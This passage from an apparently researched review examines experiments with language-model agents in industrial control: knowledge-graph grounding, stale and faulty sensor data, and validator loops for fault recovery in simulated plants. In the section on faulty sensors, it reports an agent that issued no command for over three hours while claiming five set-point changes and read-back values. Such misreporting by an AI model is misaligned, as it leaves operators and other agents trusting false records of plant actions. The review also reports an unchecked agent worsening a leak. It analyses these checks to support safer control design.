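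Language models also seem to lack knowledge of specific numbers. Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, built a graph of 4,329 triples from nine documents on computer-controlled machining. Their system, ARKNESS, retrieves triples that resemble the question and can follow links from them to others. They tested seven models on multiple-choice questions, some about general content and others about figures such as feed rates.

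On the general questions, the graph raised accuracy by at most 6.6 points, because the models already answered 87–94% correctly. On the numerical questions, it raised accuracy from 37% to 58% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and from 33% to 58% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. One open question asked for the diameter of a number 82 drill, which is 0.0125 inches. Without the graph, Llama 3.2 3B answered 0.820 inches and GPT-4o answered 0.0120 inches. With the graph, both answered correctly.

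Hoang and colleagues also deleted triples at random, leaving 25%, 50% or 75% of the graph. For general questions, 25% of the graph was enough for the largest improvement, about 3%. For numerical questions, the improvement grew as they kept more of the graph. This makes sense because several passages may explain what a five-axis machine does, but only one entry may contain the diameter of a particular drill. A plant's operating limit is also more likely to appear in only one entry.

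However, GPT-4o wrote the questions from the same documents it had converted into the graph, so answering with the graph was close to taking an open-book exam. The correct answer was whatever the document stated, such as a cutting speed of 90 feet per minute for drilling 4140 steel. Without the graph, Llama 3.1 8B gave a range of 50 to 300, which includes 90 but is too wide for setting a machine. None of the answers went to a machine, and the questions didn't require live data.

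### Knowledge alongside other context

The value of a knowledge graph also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) measured this on an agent that operates ParaView, a program for displaying physical simulation results. Typical tasks were to draw a slice through the airflow behind an aircraft or to save an image at a given size. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 50 tasks with three attempts each. The prompts differed in how much they included of the program's current state, catalogues of what the agent can do, and a list of ParaView's programming commands.

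| Context in the prompt | Successes without the graph, of 150 | Successes with the graph, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 0 | 37 |
| Current state | 0 | 36 |
| Current state and catalogues | 42 | 89 |
| Current state, catalogues and command list | 82 | 93 |

The researchers built the graph from manuals, videos and the agent's own exploration of the program. It more than doubled the number of successes when the command list was missing. With everything else present, it added only 11 successes, which could easily be chance. The graph includes 1,552 command definitions, so it partly duplicates the list. If the researchers had removed the graph only from the fullest version, they would have seen little benefit from building it.

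The first two rows also show that current state alone made no difference. Adding it to the graph didn't help either, presumably because the agent's difficulty was in finding the right commands. Additional training had a larger effect than the fullest version of retrieval. When Grosvenor and colleagues trained the model to turn planned actions into ParaView commands, successes rose from 82 to 110 without the graph.

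Of the experiments on knowledge, this one is closest in form to control, because the agent reads a state, issues commands and changes something. It is otherwise unlike running a plant, because the program supplies the exact state, nothing changes while the model is reasoning, and a wrong command only spoils a picture. The researchers also used the same goals repeatedly during development, so the success rates may overstate performance on new tasks.

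In *little m*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) separated general knowledge from the facts of a particular process. Their agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a description and a diagram of an industrial process and writes an optimisation problem that specifies the variables to adjust, the objective, and constraints such as mass balances and operating limits. It can draw on a store of 55 entries that link common industrial problems to suitable methods and types of constraints.

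They scored its output against expert-checked answers for 50 textbook cases. For the constraints, software paired each generated constraint with the most similar one in the answer and gave the pair a similarity w between 0 and 1. The score combines two ratios:

P = Σw / (number of generated constraints)

R = Σw / (number of constraints in the answer)

score = 2PR / (P + R)

An invented constraint lowers precision (P), and a missing one lowers recall (R). A missing safety interlock counts no more than a missing trivial bound, and a correct constraint can lose points if it is written differently from the reference answer.

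| Version | Variables | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.733 | 0.518 | 0.418 |
| Without retrieved knowledge | 0.720 | 0.510 | 0.381 |
| Without the process diagram | 0.723 | 0.468 | 0.383 |
| With some facts about the process withheld | 0.721 | 0.431 | 0.314 |
| Facts withheld, but the agent may ask for them | 0.802 | 0.443 | 0.423 |

Withholding facts about the process, such as its structure or operating limits, lowered the constraint score by 0.104. Removing the general knowledge lowered it by only 0.037. The agent could recover the loss from withheld facts by asking questions, which a simulated user answered if they were relevant to one of those facts. Ye and colleagues don't give margins of error. The score for variables was higher after questioning than with the full description, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths shouldn't be given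 much weight.

The result is still useful for writing prompts. With a capable model, facts about the plant deserve priority over textbook methods. But the researchers did not pass the generated problems to software that could solve them, or use the solutions to run a process. The task belongs to engineering design, where a person reviews the output before it reaches a plant.

### Whether the form of the data matters

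Gautam's (2025) Aalto University thesis, *Impact of Ontologies and Data Structures on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, kept the information the same and changed how it was stored and searched. The data came from the component catalogue of Visual Components, a program for simulating production lines. GPT-4o generated questions from the catalogue, such as which mobile robots can carry 100 kg. The table shows how many answers Gautam judged correct on sets of 50 questions.

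| Storage and retrieval method | Correct answers, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge graph, with queries written by the model | 23 |
| Knowledge graph, searched by similarity and keywords | 36 |
| Knowledge graph, searched the same way and then by following links | 48 |
| Relational database, with similarity search added | 46 |
| Plain records, searched by similarity, with definitions of the fields in the prompt | 50 |

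Following links made the graph much more useful, but plain records did just as well. On a larger set of 200 questions, plain records still gave 192 correct answers. This seems to contradict the experiment by Tufek and colleagues, in which similarity search over a graph file produced no correct queries. The results probably differ because the questions were different and the data were divided differently. A component's catalogue record contains most of what is needed to answer a question about it, whereas splitting a graph file into chunks loses the links between facts.

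For the version with plain records, Gautam added field definitions and dropped the keyword search that an earlier version had combined with similarity search. Accuracy on 100 of the harder questions rose by 17 points, but because Gautam made both changes at once, either could be responsible. If the definitions raised accuracy, a short glossary of tag names might give a plant much of the benefit of an ontology at far less cost.

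The thesis uses no live data, and its system takes no actions. A wrong answer means an engineer picks the wrong item from a catalogue. Questions about a plant's faults more often depend on chains of connections, so the result for the graph with link-following is more relevant to them.

### What ordinary software achieves without the model

Most of these experiments compare two versions of the same language model. *MillBill* (2026) also reports results without a language model. The task is to turn the digital design of a metal part into a program for a milling machine. Conventional software recognises the part's features, proposes a standard sequence of operations, calculates the tool's path and simulates the cutting. The language model, Qwen3.8-27B, retrieves machining guidelines and revises the choice of operations, tools and cutting speeds.

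In simulations of 100 parts, the complete system left 97.4% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design. Without the model and the knowledge it retrieves, the figure was 97.0%. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model that wrote its own geometry code, reached 94.3%. The conventional software therefore accounted for nearly all of the result. However, the score covers only the shape of the part, not machining time or tool wear, which the model's choice of cutting speeds could affect.

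Rules outside the model can have a measurable effect of their own. Grosvenor and colleagues cite an earlier ablation on software that prepares aircraft shapes for airflow simulation, where switching off the fixed rules reduced the share of the aircraft's surface that met the requirements from 98% to 85%. Engineers who have plant knowledge in a precise form can therefore put it into ordinary code, where it applies every time, instead of relying on the model to use it correctly.

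Both examples concern preparation before anything runs. In a plant, the comparable baseline would be a PLC program or a table of fault responses, given the same sensor data as the agent. Without that baseline, an experiment can show that data improve a language model's decisions, but not that the plant needs a language model to make them.

### What the designs jointly support

Together, the experiments suggest that supplied facts help when the task depends on them and the model can't get them another way. This would explain why the dictionary entries did little for the stronger models, why the ParaView graph lost most of its value next to a command list, and why exact figures mattered more than general descriptions. If so, retrieved textbook knowledge should become less useful as models improve, because newer models have learned more of it. Current readings, local tag names and a plant's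 own limits should remain necessary, because training can't supply them.

The argument for supplying plant state is the strongest, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The results of the only factory experiment that withheld it are compatible with no effect. However, the experiment used a simulation in which the agent's own commands caused almost every change, so the conversation history was nearly as good as a snapshot of the plant's state. In a working plant, operators open valves by hand and other controllers move materials, and an agent can't reconstruct those changes from its own commands.

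A better test would run four versions of the same agent on the same faults: with plant state, with plant knowledge, with both and with neither. The researchers could then calculate whether each makes the other more useful:

interaction = [S(both) − S(knowledge only)] − [S(state only) − S(neither)]

The first two rows of the ParaView table give an interaction of about zero, but only because state had no effect there. In a plant the interaction should be positive, since a rule such as "don't start the pump while the inlet valve is closed" and the valve's position are useful only together. The test should include a conventional program with the same sensors, and something other than the agent should cause some of the changes in the plant.

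## Tests with abnormal, missing or delayed data

In the experiments described so far, researchers supplied either good data or none. Plant data usually fails in messier ways, such as when a sensor breaks halfway through a job or a reading arrives late. Several experiments have tested agents in situations like these, but most took place outside factories.

### Unexpected events on the Stuttgart line

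Xia and colleagues tested their event-log design on 100 recorded situations. To create them, a person operated the laboratory line by hand while the digital twin logged the events. Each test case consists of the prompt an agent would have received at that moment, the correct command and a short reason for it. The operating procedure in the prompt covers 68 of the situations. The other 32 are exceptions, such as missing parts, sensor failures and abnormal requests, for which the prompt has no instructions.

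A command counted as correct only if it matched the reference. The table shows the percentage of correct commands before and after fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples of a particular task.

| Model | Routine, before | Exceptions, before | All, before | Exceptions, after | All, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 41 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87 | 50 | 75 | 97 | 95 |
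| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 3 | 37 | 91 | 96 |
| Qwen2 72B | 85 | 38 | 70 | 31 | 66 |
| Qwen2 7B | 63 | 69 | 65 | 97 | 97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34 | 19 | 29 | 9 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 | 63 | 45 | Unusable output | Unusable output |

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Xia and colleagues consider 100% accuracy a common requirement for repetitive operations. GPT-4o achieved this in the 68 routine cases, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of about 4%.

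GPT-4o got only 13 of the 32 exceptions right, fewer than two much smaller models, Qwen2 7B (22) and Mistral 7B (20). Both smaller models did better on exceptions than on routine cases, possibly because many exceptions have the same correct answer, such as calling a supervisor. A model that tends to call for help would then score well without diagnosing anything. A simple program that calls the supervisor whenever the procedure doesn't cover an event would be a useful baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

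In the case of the stalled conveyor C1, the reference command was `alert_to_supervisor('conveyor C1 failure')`, but a model answered with `conveyor_1_run('reverse', 2)`. Its stated reason correctly mentions the failure, so the mistake was in the response. A belt that is reported as not moving could have at least three causes:

- **A jam.** Reversing may free the carrier, or wedge it more tightly.
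- **A dead motor.** Reversing does nothing.
- **A faulty sensor.** The belt did move, and reversing takes the carrier away from where it should be.

Calling the supervisor is reasonable in all three cases. Reversing could be the right choice if the prompt also included a motor current reading or a second position reading that pointed to a jam.

Human raters gave GPT-4o's reasons for its commands in the exceptions an average of 4.0 points out of five, although 19 of the 32 commands were wrong. Even if the reasons for the correct commands all scored five, the reasons for the wrong ones averaged more than three. An operator who approves commands by reading the reasons would therefore often find a wrong command plausible.

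The results after fine-tuning do not show how the models handle unexpected events, because the training and test cases were the same. In the 2024 version of their paper, Xia and colleagues state that they trained the models on the test dataset because the machine mostly repeats the same tasks and they wanted to find out whether a model could learn them. GPT-4o's score of 100% therefore shows that it could learn 100 correct responses, which a lookup table could also store. The paper mentions a separate experiment with held-out cases but gives no scores for it. Xia's thesis describes the training data only as examples collected during operation, and its results table leaves out Qwen2 72B, which got worse with a less resource-intensive training method, and Mistral 7B.

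The test also provides little evidence of how the model handles bad data. In the conveyor case, the model knew that something had failed, unlike with the silent faults simulated by Köhle and colleagues. The researchers didn't systematically delete, freeze or delay values.

### Delayed data in a robot simulation

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) deliberately delayed an agent's data. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and place it in a target zone. Llama 3 planned the movements in 75 runs, and a fixed script planned them in another 75 with the same starting conditions. In 15 runs per planner, the software was set to supply an old position of the block instead of the current one. Both planners succeeded in all 15.

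All the delayed runs had the same half-second lag, although Joy requested delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. The simulation had been running for only half a second when the planner received its data, so there was no older position to supply. In that half second, the block dropped 2.5 cm and settled on the table. The gripper tolerates an error of about 3.5 cm, so it could still grasp the block. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the error exceeds that tolerance or the block is still moving.

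It is also weak evidence that the two planners are equally robust. According to Joy's description, the script reads the block's true position directly from the simulator, so the delay may never have affected it. The model's response time wasn't counted either. Runs with Llama 3 took 15.8 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for the model, but each run could last at most 5.25 seconds in simulated time. The simulation must therefore have been paused while the model was planning. In a working plant, the data would have grown older during that wait.

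Joy also tested a slipping grip and targets beyond the arm's reach, and again found the same success rates for both planners. The rates differed only when software damaged the text of the plan. Llama 3 then failed all 15 runs because a validator rejected every plan, while the script succeeded in all 15 because its plans were never converted to text. This difference reflects the interface and doesn't show how well either planner copes with bad sensor data.

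### When the situation keeps changing

Agents that operate computer screens have faced a harder version of this test. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared three conditions. In "Paused", the screen doesn't change while the agent computes. In "Replay", the agent receives changing screenshots, but its response remains valid until it acts. In "Live", the situation changes, so a correct response can become wrong before it arrives.

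One agent succeeded in 96% of Replay runs but only 29% of Live runs. It received the same observations at the same times in both, so the difference came from its responses becoming invalid. The formula of Merimi and colleagues predicts this kind of loss. A test that pauses the world, as Joy's simulation apparently did, would not detect it.

In another task, the agent had to click on a moving balloon. At the three higher speeds tested, it always missed when it used the balloon's original position. When software replaced that position with the latest observed one just before the click, it always hit, even though the model responded no faster. Each result is based on 100 trials. With a smaller model, the same method raised success across three tasks from 0% to 69%.

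If the data behind a command have changed, plant software could use this method instead of cancelling the command. For example, a model might decide to fill a tank to 80%, and ordinary code could calculate the required volume from a new level reading just before the transfer. This works only if the decision is still right. If the tank has gone out of service in the meantime, the model has to decide again.

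More frequent observation doesn't necessarily help a model cope with a change during a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested models that control robots directly from observations, with and without a change in the scene during the task. When one of them, π₀.₅, received a new observation after every eight actions, it succeeded in 80.0% of runs without a change and 67.2% with one. With a new observation after every two actions, the figures were 74.1% and 61.1%. The loss was about 13 percentage points either way, so outdated observations were not the only cause.

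### Incomplete and conflicting information

The experiments on incomplete and conflicting information also come from settings other than factories. When records were incomplete, the small models that Min and colleagues tested often guessed "no" instead of answering "unknown".

When old and new information conflict, an agent may have the new value and still not act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined agents that use tools and a long-term memory. In 55 difficult test episodes, the prompt contained the correct, most recent value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval hardly changed this. Even with a complete transcript of earlier conversations, agents ignored up to half of the facts in tasks that required several of them.

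The same study added outdated records to the memory. When a language model extracted the facts, the memory system accepted corrupted records that fixed text patterns had rejected. On the study's scale, the harm was 0.20 with the language model and at most 0.05 with the patterns, although the 0.20 was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A fixed parser is therefore probably safer for plant data with a known format, such as alarm messages.

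*STALE* (2026) tested 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly invalidates something an assistant has stored about its user. Models that recognised a memory as outdated didn't necessarily act on the update. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true. A plant operator might similarly ask how long P101 will take to fill the tank, although the log shows that technicians have removed P101. A well-grounded agent should correct the assumption before calculating anything.

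The hardest conflicts in *STALE* were those in which one change invalidates other facts. For example, if technicians fit a smaller pump, every filling time based on the old one becomes wrong. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which stored facts depend on which others, so that software can re-evaluate them after a change. It also keeps outdated facts as history, which a plant needs for investigating past faults. Relevance search can't separate outdated entries from current ones, because both match a search for the pump.

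### Whether agents re-read a value

Cheng and colleagues, whose tests showed that models are poor at deciding when to call a tool again, also looked at why. They tested 18 models on 3,016 conversations for which people had clearly agreed on whether a new call was needed. Their score is the average of two proportions:

score = ½ × (share of necessary calls made + share of unnecessary calls avoided)

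A model that always calls the tool therefore scores 50%, the same as one that never does. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With timestamps, most models made more calls of both kinds, so they re-read the data more often but not much more selectively. They also made more calls in longer conversations, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a sign of how old the data was. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts.

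Giving models the elapsed time, instead of having them calculate it, helped little. A general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, but few of the others. Additional training produced large gains in small open models. Unlike Xia and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues tested on scenarios not in the training set, so these gains can't come from memorised answers.

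Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured what re-reading achieves. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through, software replaced one observation with an older one or removed its content. The researchers then continued each run twice from the same point, once with a new observation and once without. They called it a rescue if re-reading turned a failure into a success, and a harm if it did the opposite:

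average effect = rescue rate − harm rate

An average of zero could mean that re-reading never matters, or that it rescues and ruins equally many runs.

Xiao and colleagues used these results to train a small program that decides when to re-read. On 75 new tasks, each with four kinds of observation, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, a net gain of nine runs in 300. When the observation was more severely outdated, the gain was 9.3 percentage points. The program never triggered a re-read when the observation was correct. Other tests showed that the new information explained only part of the benefit of re-reading, so the interruption itself may have helped the agent reconsider.

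In this simulation, a re-read uses one of the agent's actions and lengthens its prompt. Plant software can usually avoid both by re-reading the sensor and replacing the old value in the prompt, so there is less reason to limit re-reads in a plant.

### Faulty sensors in building control

Buildings are a closer comparison because they have sensors, actuators and set points. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 zones for 30 days, with a ventilation decision every 15 minutes. The controllers were simple programs, not language models. They increased ventilation when the carbon dioxide reading reached 1,000 parts per million. The simulation kept the true concentration separate from the sensor reading, which could drift, contain noise or be missing. A reference controller, called the oracle, received the true value.

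The main measure was how often a controller's action a differed from the oracle's action a* over T decisions:

disagreement = (number of decisions where a ≠ a*) / T

With ordinary sensor errors, a controller using raw readings disagreed with the oracle in 2.59% of decisions. When the drift was eight times as large, this rose to 7.00%, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. A filter that took the median of the last three readings increased disagreement to 6.31%, probably because it responded to changes more slowly.

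Sensor errors can do much more harm in other settings, such as when a tank is close to overflowing. In this simulation, carbon dioxide changes slowly, so a wrong decision has little effect before the next one. Better control could also help only a little, because even with perfect information, the concentration was above the threshold 41.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% when the controller never increased ventilation.

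Tests of language models in buildings have focused on detecting faults rather than controlling equipment. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes a heating and cooling simulator that can inject faults and sensor drift, with a language model assigned to detect faults. Such a diagnosis test doesn't count as "closed-loop validation" as defined in the review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), which requires that a model's output affect a real or simulated control action and that the researchers measure the response.

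False information can also come from the agent. *Narrow and Deep* reports a live temperature-control run in which the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time, it reported five set-point changes and, for four of them, gave values it claimed to have read back. It twice saw that the set point hadn't changed, and attributed the difference to the plant. If software had copied these reports into an event log, other agents would have received them as facts. A log should therefore record a command only when the interface sends it, and a reading only when it comes from the equipment.

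### The missing test

Published tests that freeze, delay or corrupt sensor values while a language model controls a plant are hard to find. A partial exception is the sensor fault in Vyas and colleagues' simulated mixing module. The missing test would run the same plant many times with data delayed by set amounts and count the agent's unsafe actions.

Much of the software needed for these tests exists. *CityLearn v3* (2026), a simulator for energy use in groups of buildings, can make a reading missing, noisy, biased, stuck at an earlier value or limited to a set range. It can also drop commands and make equipment unavailable. Researchers can schedule these failures for exact times and repeat them, and a marker distinguishes a missing reading from a true zero. A factory version would need faster processes and clear limits that an action could violate.

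For example, suppose a level reading shows 200 litres of free space in a tank, and another pipe is filling the tank at 2 litres a second. The agent may release a 100-litre batch into the tank only if there is room for it. If the reading is 30 seconds old, 140 litres of space remain and releasing the batch is safe. If it is 60 seconds old, only 80 litres remain and releasing the batch would make the tank overflow. The batch fits if the reading is at most 50 seconds old, so the test could use readings aged 0, 30, 45, 60 and 120 seconds.

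Each age should be tested with different labels, because an agent can't take account of an age that it has no way of knowing.

| Version | What the prompt contains | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | The old level with its true timestamp | Whether the agent uses the age, by re-reading or calculating the present level |
| Unlabelled | The old level without a timestamp | How much harm results when the age is unknown |
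| Stuck sensor | The old level with a current timestamp | Whether the agent notices a conflict with other readings, such as the inflow |
| Missing | No level, with an error code | Whether the agent waits, asks for help or guesses |

A command would count as unsafe if it violated a limit given the true state of the plant when it took effect. For data of age g, the rate is

U(g) = (unsafe commands at age g) / (decisions at age g)

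and the harm caused by ageing is U(g) − U(0). The test should count attempted commands separately from those that reach the equipment. In the live runs of *Narrow and Deep*, for instance, a safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands, and counting only what happened to the plant would have hidden them. It should also count safe batches that the agent failed to release, since an agent that never acts has a perfect safety record.

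The simulated plant has to keep running while the model is computing. A second set of runs with the plant paused, as in the experiment by Chen and Wang, would separate the effect of old data from the effect of a slow model. A conventional program should receive the same delayed data, and an oracle should receive the true values. The researchers would also need to check that each controller received data with the intended delay, because *Alpha* ran into difficulty with this.

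The plant test needs many runs because unsafe actions should be rare. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report no hazardous changes in 29 cases with agents that use engineering software. They warn that this result shows conformity with a fixed set of specifications, not a probability of safety. Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample, the true rate of hazardous changes could be as high as 10%. To distinguish an unsafe-action rate of 1% from one of 5%, the plant test would need about 300 independent decisions at each data age.

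## Fault recovery in simulated process plants

A language model can propose a wrong command even when it has good data, so a supervisory agent also needs a check between the model and the equipment. Since 2024, researchers at Imperial College London, later joined by a group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, have developed and tested such a check for fault recovery.

### The propose-and-check loop

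The first version, in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), controlled a temperature through a physical microcontroller. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the current version as three formulas. Software first builds the prompt p at time t:

pₜ = Φ( xₜ, fₜ, R(K, xₜ, fₜ), hₜ )

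Here x is the plant state, f is the detected fault and K is the knowledge graph, from which R retrieves the relevant part. The term h contains the reasons for any earlier rejections, and Φ joins everything into one text. The model then proposes an action â from the set A of permitted supervisory actions:

âₜ ~ π( · | pₜ ), where âₜ ∈ A

The sign ~ means that the model samples its answer, so the same prompt can lead to different proposals. Finally, a validator V returns a verdict z:

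zₜ = V( xₜ, âₜ, K, M )

M is a model of the plant, either a state machine or a simulation. If the verdict is "accept", the software carries out the action. Otherwise it adds the reason for the rejection to h and prompts the language model again. After a fixed number of rejections, an engineered fallback takes over, such as a shutdown procedure or a call to an operator.

Suppose pump P101 fails and the model proposes restarting it. The validator rejects this, and the next prompt contains a sentence such as "P101 is not available in this state". The model can then propose the bypass pump.

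Only planning and choosing commands always use a language model. Ordinary software can write the feedback from templates if engineers know which mistakes to expect.

The fallback needs its own test. In the design that Gill and colleagues describe for their 2025 experiment, a safety system takes control when the retries run out. Their published pseudocode instead sends the last proposal to the plant, although the validator has just rejected it. Anyone who reuses the pseudocode should replace this step.

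*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* tested the loop on 180 randomly generated state machines with 4 to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route from the fault state to normal operation in every machine, with at most five reprompts. A standard graph search would also find these routes, so the test doesn't justify using a language model for this task.

### What symbolic checks and trial runs catch

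| | Symbolic check | Simulated trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Compares the proposal with the state machine and the equipment list | Copies the current state into a digital twin, applies the action and calculates what follows |
| Catches | Unreachable states, invented equipment, wrong combinations of valves and pumps | Set points the plant can't reach, slow recoveries, limits crossed on the way |
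| Misses | Anything that depends on how the process develops over time | Anything the simulation gets wrong or that happens after it ends |
| Cost | Almost none, so many retries are possible | Most of the time per attempt, so only a few retries are possible |

A reactor that produces heat shows why the symbolic check isn't always enough. Its temperature stays constant only while the cooling jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. The jacket can remove at most

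Q = U · S · (T − T_c)

where U measures how well heat passes through the wall, S is the wall's area, and T − T_c is the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant at full flow. Deposits on the wall lower U. A proposed temperature set point can then lie within the permitted range and pass every symbolic check, although the reaction produces more heat than the jacket can remove. In a trial run, the temperature keeps rising with the cooling valve fully open, and the validator rejects the proposal.

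Vyas and colleagues recommend symbolic checks for choosing an operating mode and trial runs for choosing set points. If a recovery involves both, the software should check them in that order. Because trial runs are slow, the software should report the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator involved with each rejection. They also suggest limiting how often the model may repeat one kind of mistake instead of only counting attempts. After accepting a slow change, the software should keep comparing the plant with the predicted course.

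### The mixing module

Vyas and colleagues injected five faults into the simulated mixing module and ran each ten times per model. Four of the faults make the main pump's route unusable, so the agent should switch to the bypass. The fifth, a sensor fault, leaves the main route working, so the agent should stay on it.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successes of 10 | GPT-4o-mini, successes of 10 |
|---|---|---|
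| Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Pump degradation | 10 | 5 |
| Clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

The published totals of 60 of 60 and 51 of 60 apparently include the ten fault-free runs that the researchers did with each model beforehand. On faults alone, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 82% of runs rather than the reported 85%.

Neither model left out a required actuator in any of the expected activations (780 for GPT-4.1-mini and 895 for GPT-4o-mini). Vyas and colleagues credit the knowledge graph, but the query returns the actuators for the chosen state, so the model mainly has to repeat a list.

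GPT-4o-mini erred by adding to that list. With the degraded pump, it started the bypass correctly but also switched on the main pump, and 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. With the sensor fault, the planning agent often chose the bypass although the main route was available, and the action agent then carried out the wrong plan without error.

GPT-4o-mini needed a correction in nine of its ten runs with pump degradation, and reprompting fixed four of those nine. With the sensor fault, it fixed two of six. The published overall recovery rate of 80% implies that about 45 of the model's 60 runs needed correction and that about 36 of those succeeded after reprompting. Without reprompting, the model would have completed only about 15 runs. This is good evidence that the check and the feedback help, but repeated feedback often failed when the model kept misinterpreting the fault.

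Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the action agent to the actuators that the chosen route permits. Ordinary code could also send the retrieved list to the plant directly, which would remove the second model call and the mistakes it introduced but wouldn't correct a wrong choice of route.

A decision took about 4.6 seconds of model time with GPT-4.1-mini and 5.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Whole runs took longer, averaging 32.7 and 40.7 seconds, because the agents make a new decision at every change of state, and retrieval, simulation and checks also take time.

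### The stirred-tank reactor

The second experiment used a continuously fed reactor in which conventional controllers regulate temperature, liquid level and inflow. The agent could change only their three set points. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as successful if the validator accepted a proposal within five reprompts, and as a failure if the fallback was needed.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successes of 10 | GPT-4o-mini, successes of 10 |
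|---|---|---|
| Fouling (deposits on the cooling surface) | 8 | 9 |
| Pump degradation | 10 | 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Fouling and the stuck valve both limit cooling. In Vyas and colleagues' fouling example, the agent lowered the inflow so that the reaction produced less heat, which kept the reactor running at reduced output. Deciding this is harder than repeating a list of actuators, because several set points affect each other.

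The difference between the models comes almost entirely from the stuck valve (p ≈ 0.01 by Fisher's exact test). GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two reprompts to find acceptable set points. GPT-4o-mini found them on its first attempt in four runs and failed in the other six despite reprompting.

A single call to the action agent took 2.1 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.7 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. Whole runs averaged 51.9 and 43.3 seconds, respectively, which is fast enough to respond to gradual fouling.

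### Five validators on a larger plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared validators on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks that the agent can't bypass. Each of the 20 scenarios contained one to three faults. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

In one version, the software carried out any command that was valid in form. In another, a second call to the same language model judged the proposal. The digital twin ran each proposal forward for 30 minutes. The rule checks, from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), cover the evidence behind an action, the hazard, the agent's authority and the operating procedures. The last version combined these rules with a 30-minute trial run.

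| Model | No validator | Model as judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and trial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers are plant stops in 20 scenarios. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little. For most models, using an agent made a much larger difference than the choice of validator. But the study doesn't include a conventional program for comparison, and a rule that starts the standby pump whenever the duty pump fails could have handled several scenarios.

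Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, improved most with the rules. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, it did nothing without a validator but started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes with the rules. The rules require the model to record its evidence and reasons in a structured form, which may have helped as much as the checks.

In one scenario, an unchecked agent did worse than no agent. A drum below the column's condenser was leaking, and GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level set point, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about minute 23, compared with minute 46 without an agent. With the digital twin as validator, the software chose a lower throughput and a change that drew less liquid from the drum, and the plant kept running.

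In four other scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling. An offline analysis found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. In such cases, the best response may be to call for help or shut the plant down in a controlled way. Misra and colleagues therefore treat "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority.

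The simulated clock stopped during every decision, so slow validators had no disadvantage. A decision by GPT-5 nano in the event-driven version took 8 seconds without a validator, 28 with the rules and 118 with the digital twin. Mistral 7B with the twin averaged 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) on the researchers' own hardware. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped after 6.9 minutes without intervention. An average decision by Mistral 7B with the twin would have come too late once the time to detect the fault was added.

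### Whether the knowledge graph made the difference

Vyas and colleagues conclude that their knowledge graph gives the agents enough grounding to make correct decisions. It was enough for GPT-4.1-mini in the mixing module, but neither experiment tested the agents without the graph, so the results can't show whether the model needed it. On a similar module with one fault, GPT-4o had chosen all the right actions from a plain-text description.

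Vyas and colleagues also supplied the type and location of the fault, though finding these is often the hardest part of a recovery. In *OperAItor*, the agents worked from the uncertain diagnosis of a simple program, which ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios and among its top three in all of them.

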